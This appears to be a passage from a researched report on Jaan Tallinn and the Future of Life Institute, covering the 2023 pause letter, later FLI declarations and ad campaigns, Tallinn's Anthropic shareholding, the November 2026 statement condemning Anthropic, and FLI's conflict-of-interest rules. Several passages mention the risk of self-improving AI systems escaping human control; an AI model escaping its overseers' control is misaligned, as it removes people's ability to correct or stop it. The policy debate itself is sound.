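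By Tallinn's reasoning, the labs refused to pause because competition had trapped them. That may be right, and FLI believed that the companies would privately have liked a pause. But the labs may also have thought the risk much lower than Tallinn did, or the benefits of going ahead much greater. Their refusal alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The letter's political effect is hard to measure. FLI reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to urge governments to adopt UNESCO's AI ethics principles faster. Tegmark spoke at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in October 2023, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November. The letter probably helped make a pause a respectable subject for politicians and journalists. But ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter and GPT-4 only two weeks before, and they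 would have drawn political attention to AI anyway.

The letter's effect on public opinion is even less certain. Tallinn had only anecdotal evidence that people supported a pause once they thought about the risks. The number of signatures shows that FLI could reach far more people than before, but the signers are not a representative sample of the public.

| FLI open letter | Main demand | Signatures |
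|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | No machine decisions to kill | Over 5,000 |
| AI regulation, 2020 | EU rules that allow for future AI | Over 120 |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Six-month halt above GPT-4 | 31,810 |
| Long-view leadership, 2024 | Action on several global threats | 2,672 |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Conditional prohibition | 134,015 |

### From Vienna to the Pro-Human declaration

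Tallinn's most prominent public appearance for FLI after the letter was his April 2024 speech on autonomous weapons in Vienna, where Aguirre and another FLI colleague spoke on panels. The subject was close to his 2023 argument that people lose control over an outcome whenever they delegate decisions to machines. FLI has continued this campaign, co-sponsoring a forum in New York in September 2026 where ministers called for negotiations on a binding treaty.

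FLI's demands on AI in general later came closer to what Tallinn had privately wanted in 2023. In October 2025 it released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause letter, which had set a minimum period, the statement set conditions that might never be met.

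The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Whether Tallinn signed is unconfirmed. The change in FLI's position matches his views, but that does not show he caused it, since his fellow directors may have reached the same conclusion.

FLI then tried to turn this mixture of supporters into a political coalition. According to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), it brought about 90 leaders from the left and right to a private meeting in New Orleans, and they learned who else was attending only when they arrived. The article dates the meeting to January 2025, though January 2026 would fit better with later events. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which over 700 public figures signed. The declaration calls above all for AI to strengthen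 human abilities and communities and not replace people.

An $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", accompanied the declaration. It cost more than FLI spent on media and outreach in all of 2025. The advertisements targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to SpaceWar. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House complained that FLI's "doomerism" would slow innovation and help China, much as the Center for Data Innovation had argued in 2023.

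Tallinn has no documented role in the New Orleans meeting, the declaration or the advertising beyond his duties as a director, though he called for a moratorium under his own name in December 2026.

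## Tallinn's stake in Anthropic and the institute's campaign against the company

Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The shares were reportedly worth about $18 billion after the company went public in November 2026. The day before trading began, FLI, on whose board he sits, condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that could escape human control. Tallinn was not an original signatory of the public statement FLI was promoting, but less than three weeks later he called for a moratorium on training new AI models that would also apply to Anthropic.

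### The investments and his reasons for them

Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, which Google later bought. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million. That total includes other investors' money, so it does not show how much Tallinn put in.

The $18 billion figure comes from *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026), but Faisal does not say who calculated it or at what share price. At that figure, Tallinn would own roughly 1% of the company. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17. The Associated Press (November 2026), in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives a closing value of only $1.27 trillion but also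 reports that the value briefly passed $2 trillion that day. The Associated Press figure is more consistent with that peak, because it implies a value of about $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50.

The conflict is large even by a rough estimate. If Tallinn's shares are worth $18 billion, a 1% fall in their price would cost him $180 million on paper, nearly four times what FLI spent in 2025.

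Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had been of two minds about Anthropic. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also saw this as "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up AI development. He did not want a seat on Anthropic's board himself. He wanted a director who would represent "the things that I'm worried about" and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy.

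Whether the investment did good or harm depends partly on whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. The harder that would have been, the more leverage Tallinn had over the company, and the more responsible he was for adding a competitor to the race. Any leverage he had in 2021 has probably shrunk. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering alone, more than 650 times as much as in the round he led.

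By 2023 Tallinn himself was unhappy with the results, and Semafor's headline reported that he thought he had failed.

It is unclear what he will do with the gains. His 2020 pledge, which depended on the price of ether, did not oblige him to give away what he makes from Anthropic. The $18 billion is about 350 times the total of his 2024 grants. If he gave much of it to AI safety groups, they too would have an interest in Anthropic's share price, at least until he had sold the shares.

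### The statement of 18 November 2026

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) says that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Tallinn has also sat on CAIS's board, so the dispute set two organisations he had helped to govern against a company he partly owned.

The signatories' main complaint concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help to build their own. They say Anthropic warns that such systems could escape human control while racing to build them first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that suits it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

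CAIS recruited people who usually disagree about AI. The signatories included safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open-source software and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Two of FLI's five directors, Tegmark and Aguirre, signed under their FLI titles, as did Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer. Tallinn, Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark were not on the list on 18 November.

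Tallinn does not appear to have explained his absence from the list, and two other directors were also missing, so it is weak evidence of anything. He may have wanted to protect his investment, or to avoid the legal trouble a large shareholder could face for attacking a company the day before it sells shares to the public. He may also have objected to singling out one company when several were doing similar work.

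Several people Tallinn had worked with or funded did sign, including Huw Price, MIRI's president Nate Soares and Conjecture's former chief executive Connor Leahy. Their ties to him evidently did not stop them from attacking Anthropic.

Tegmark and Aguirre went further in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the same day. Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. He urged people to consider, before the share sale, whether the return was worth risking the lives of their loved ones. Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop this work immediately and to press for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. FLI did not mention in the announcement that one of its directors was a large Anthropic shareholder.

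FLI also misquoted the statement. It attributed to the signatories a demand to "curb Anthropic’s political influence", which is not in the text CAIS released. FLI probably worked from an earlier draft. If so, it knew about the statement in advance, and the board could have discussed it before FLI joined in.

Much of FLI's evidence came from Anthropic's disclosures. In its filing for the share sale, the company said that Claude was writing over 90% of its code. It also warned that progress might "imminently" meet the company's definition of dramatic acceleration by AI. FLI cited a report by the evaluator METR as evidence that Anthropic's work had nearly doubled the speed of AI development. It also criticised Anthropic for dropping promises to pause unsafe development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

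These facts support the charge that Anthropic is pursuing something it calls dangerous. They offer weaker support for Tegmark's claim that it is the worst offender, because FLI gave no comparable figures for OpenAI or Google. This method also favors companies that disclose less about their research.

Anthropic's leaders accept much of the warning. FLI quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to Faisal, Anthropic later delayed its next major model by six weeks to put a "speed limit" on self-improvement. FLI, however, wanted the work to stop.

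### Tallinn's call for a moratorium

Tallinn made his own position public in a BBC interview with Laura Kuenssberg in early December. He said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control, and that no government had realised what was about to happen. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that he called for global regulation and a moratorium on training further models, though people could keep using existing ones.

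Tallinn's argument was close to FLI's. He said AI's abilities were growing exponentially because AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". In the published accounts of the interview, he did not single out Anthropic as the worst offender. But he praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which could have cost him money.

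*Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) notes that the BBC also reported critics' views. Some critics think the largest developers call for rules to protect their lead, and others regard stark predictions about AI as product hype.

The first objection is partly valid against Tallinn's proposal. If all training stopped but existing models stayed on sale, Anthropic could keep selling its products without the cost of training new ones, and no newcomer could overtake it with a better model. But investors presumably value the company so highly because they expect its models to improve. A moratorium would therefore be more likely to lower the value of Tallinn's shares than to raise it.

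In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) reported on 6 December that Britain's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, thought domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI. Tallinn's demand for global regulation partly answers this, because international rules would also bind developers outside Britain. But governments would still have to agree, and Tallinn thought they were "still like nowhere" on the subject.

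OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan also disagree about what to limit. Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied on 4 December that this measure misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches skills such as coding. He argued that limiting only the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

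Tallinn's moratorium would avoid that problem if it covered every stage of training. In 2023 he proposed banning models that needed more than 10²⁵ operations, but that limit looks less adequate now. An Anthropic co-founder said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than ten times the limit. Companies have therefore made models far more capable than those of 2023 without vastly exceeding it.

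### The institute's rules on donors and conflicts of interest

FLI changed its public description of Tallinn's role sometime between 27 June and 13 November 2026. The earlier wording appeared on its finances page with the 2024 figures, and the later wording with the 2025 figures.

| Subject | Page with 2024 figures | Page with 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's policy positions | The board and FLI teams decide them | FLI teams develop them, and the board makes sure they fit the mission |
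| Tallinn | The exception to the rule that donors do not influence positions | One of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others |
| Other donors | No influence | No influence |
| Donations from AI companies | None from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence | The same rule, now naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI |

The new wording makes Tallinn's role sound more ordinary, but it does not show that his powers changed. He still has one vote, as he did before the change. The Future of Life Institute now states that "no other donor" influences its positions, which still implies that Tallinn does. Buterin has no role in decisions under either version.

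The change came before the November statement. FLI may have been preparing for questions about Tallinn's shares, or it may simply have rewritten the page when it updated the yearly figures.

FLI links to its conflict-of-interest policy from both versions of the page, but does not explain there what a director with a financial interest must do. It also does not say whether Tallinn has ever withdrawn from a decision about Anthropic. His being under the same policy as his colleagues therefore reveals little, particularly as none of them is known to have a comparable stake in an AI company.

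Many US charities base their conflict-of-interest policies on a sample from the Internal Revenue Service. The sample requires directors to disclose a financial interest in any business the charity has a transaction or arrangement with, and to leave the meeting while the others vote on it. These rules are meant to stop directors from profiting at the charity's expense. A public campaign against a company involves no transaction with it, so a policy that followed the sample closely might not require Tallinn to withdraw from a vote on the campaign.

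FLI's rule on donations bars gifts from AI companies but does not mention their shareholders. If Tallinn sold some of his Anthropic shares and gave the proceeds to FLI, he would be the donor, and FLI could accept the gift without breaking the rule as written.

### Whether the stake affects the institute

In November, FLI's chair called Anthropic the worst company in the industry on a matter of human survival and discouraged people from buying its shares just before they went on sale. Tallinn either did not try to prevent this or failed to. The episode is strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry that a director with $18 billion in Anthropic would discourage FLI from criticising the company.

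But the campaign does not prove that his stake has no effect. The other directors may have outvoted him, or he may have stayed out of the discussion. In either case, the campaign would show that FLI can act against his interests, but not whether those interests influence him when he takes part. The campaign may also have cost him very little. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price the next day, and a director who expected the market to ignore FLI could have let the campaign go ahead.

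Any influence would be harder to spot in what FLI chose not to do, such as condemning Anthropic earlier or demanding stronger measures. FLI's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade among the AI companies it assessed in summer 2025. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the grade was only a C+ and outside experts assigned it.

Tallinn's public statements also count against the idea that he is protecting the company. He criticised its refusal to sign the pause letter in 2023, and in 2026 he welcomed government action against one of its models. If he expects extinction within a few years, he has less reason than most shareholders to care about the long-term value of his shares. He might still want the money to spend on preventing extinction, which would give him a reason to hope Anthropic does well in the meantime.

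The minutes of FLI's board meetings in autumn 2026 would be the best evidence, because they should show whether Tallinn disclosed his holding, whether he took part in any discussion of the condemnation, and how he voted. If he supported the condemnation, it would be much harder to argue that his stake compromises FLI. If he asked for milder wording and FLI agreed, the concern about his stake would be justified even though the final text was harsh.

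For earlier years, the most useful test would be to compare how FLI responded when Anthropic and its competitors did similar things, such as weakening a safety policy or opposing a bill. If FLI consistently criticized Anthropic more slowly or mildly, that would suggest that Tallinn's stake mattered, especially if the difference disappeared in decisions from which he had withdrawn.
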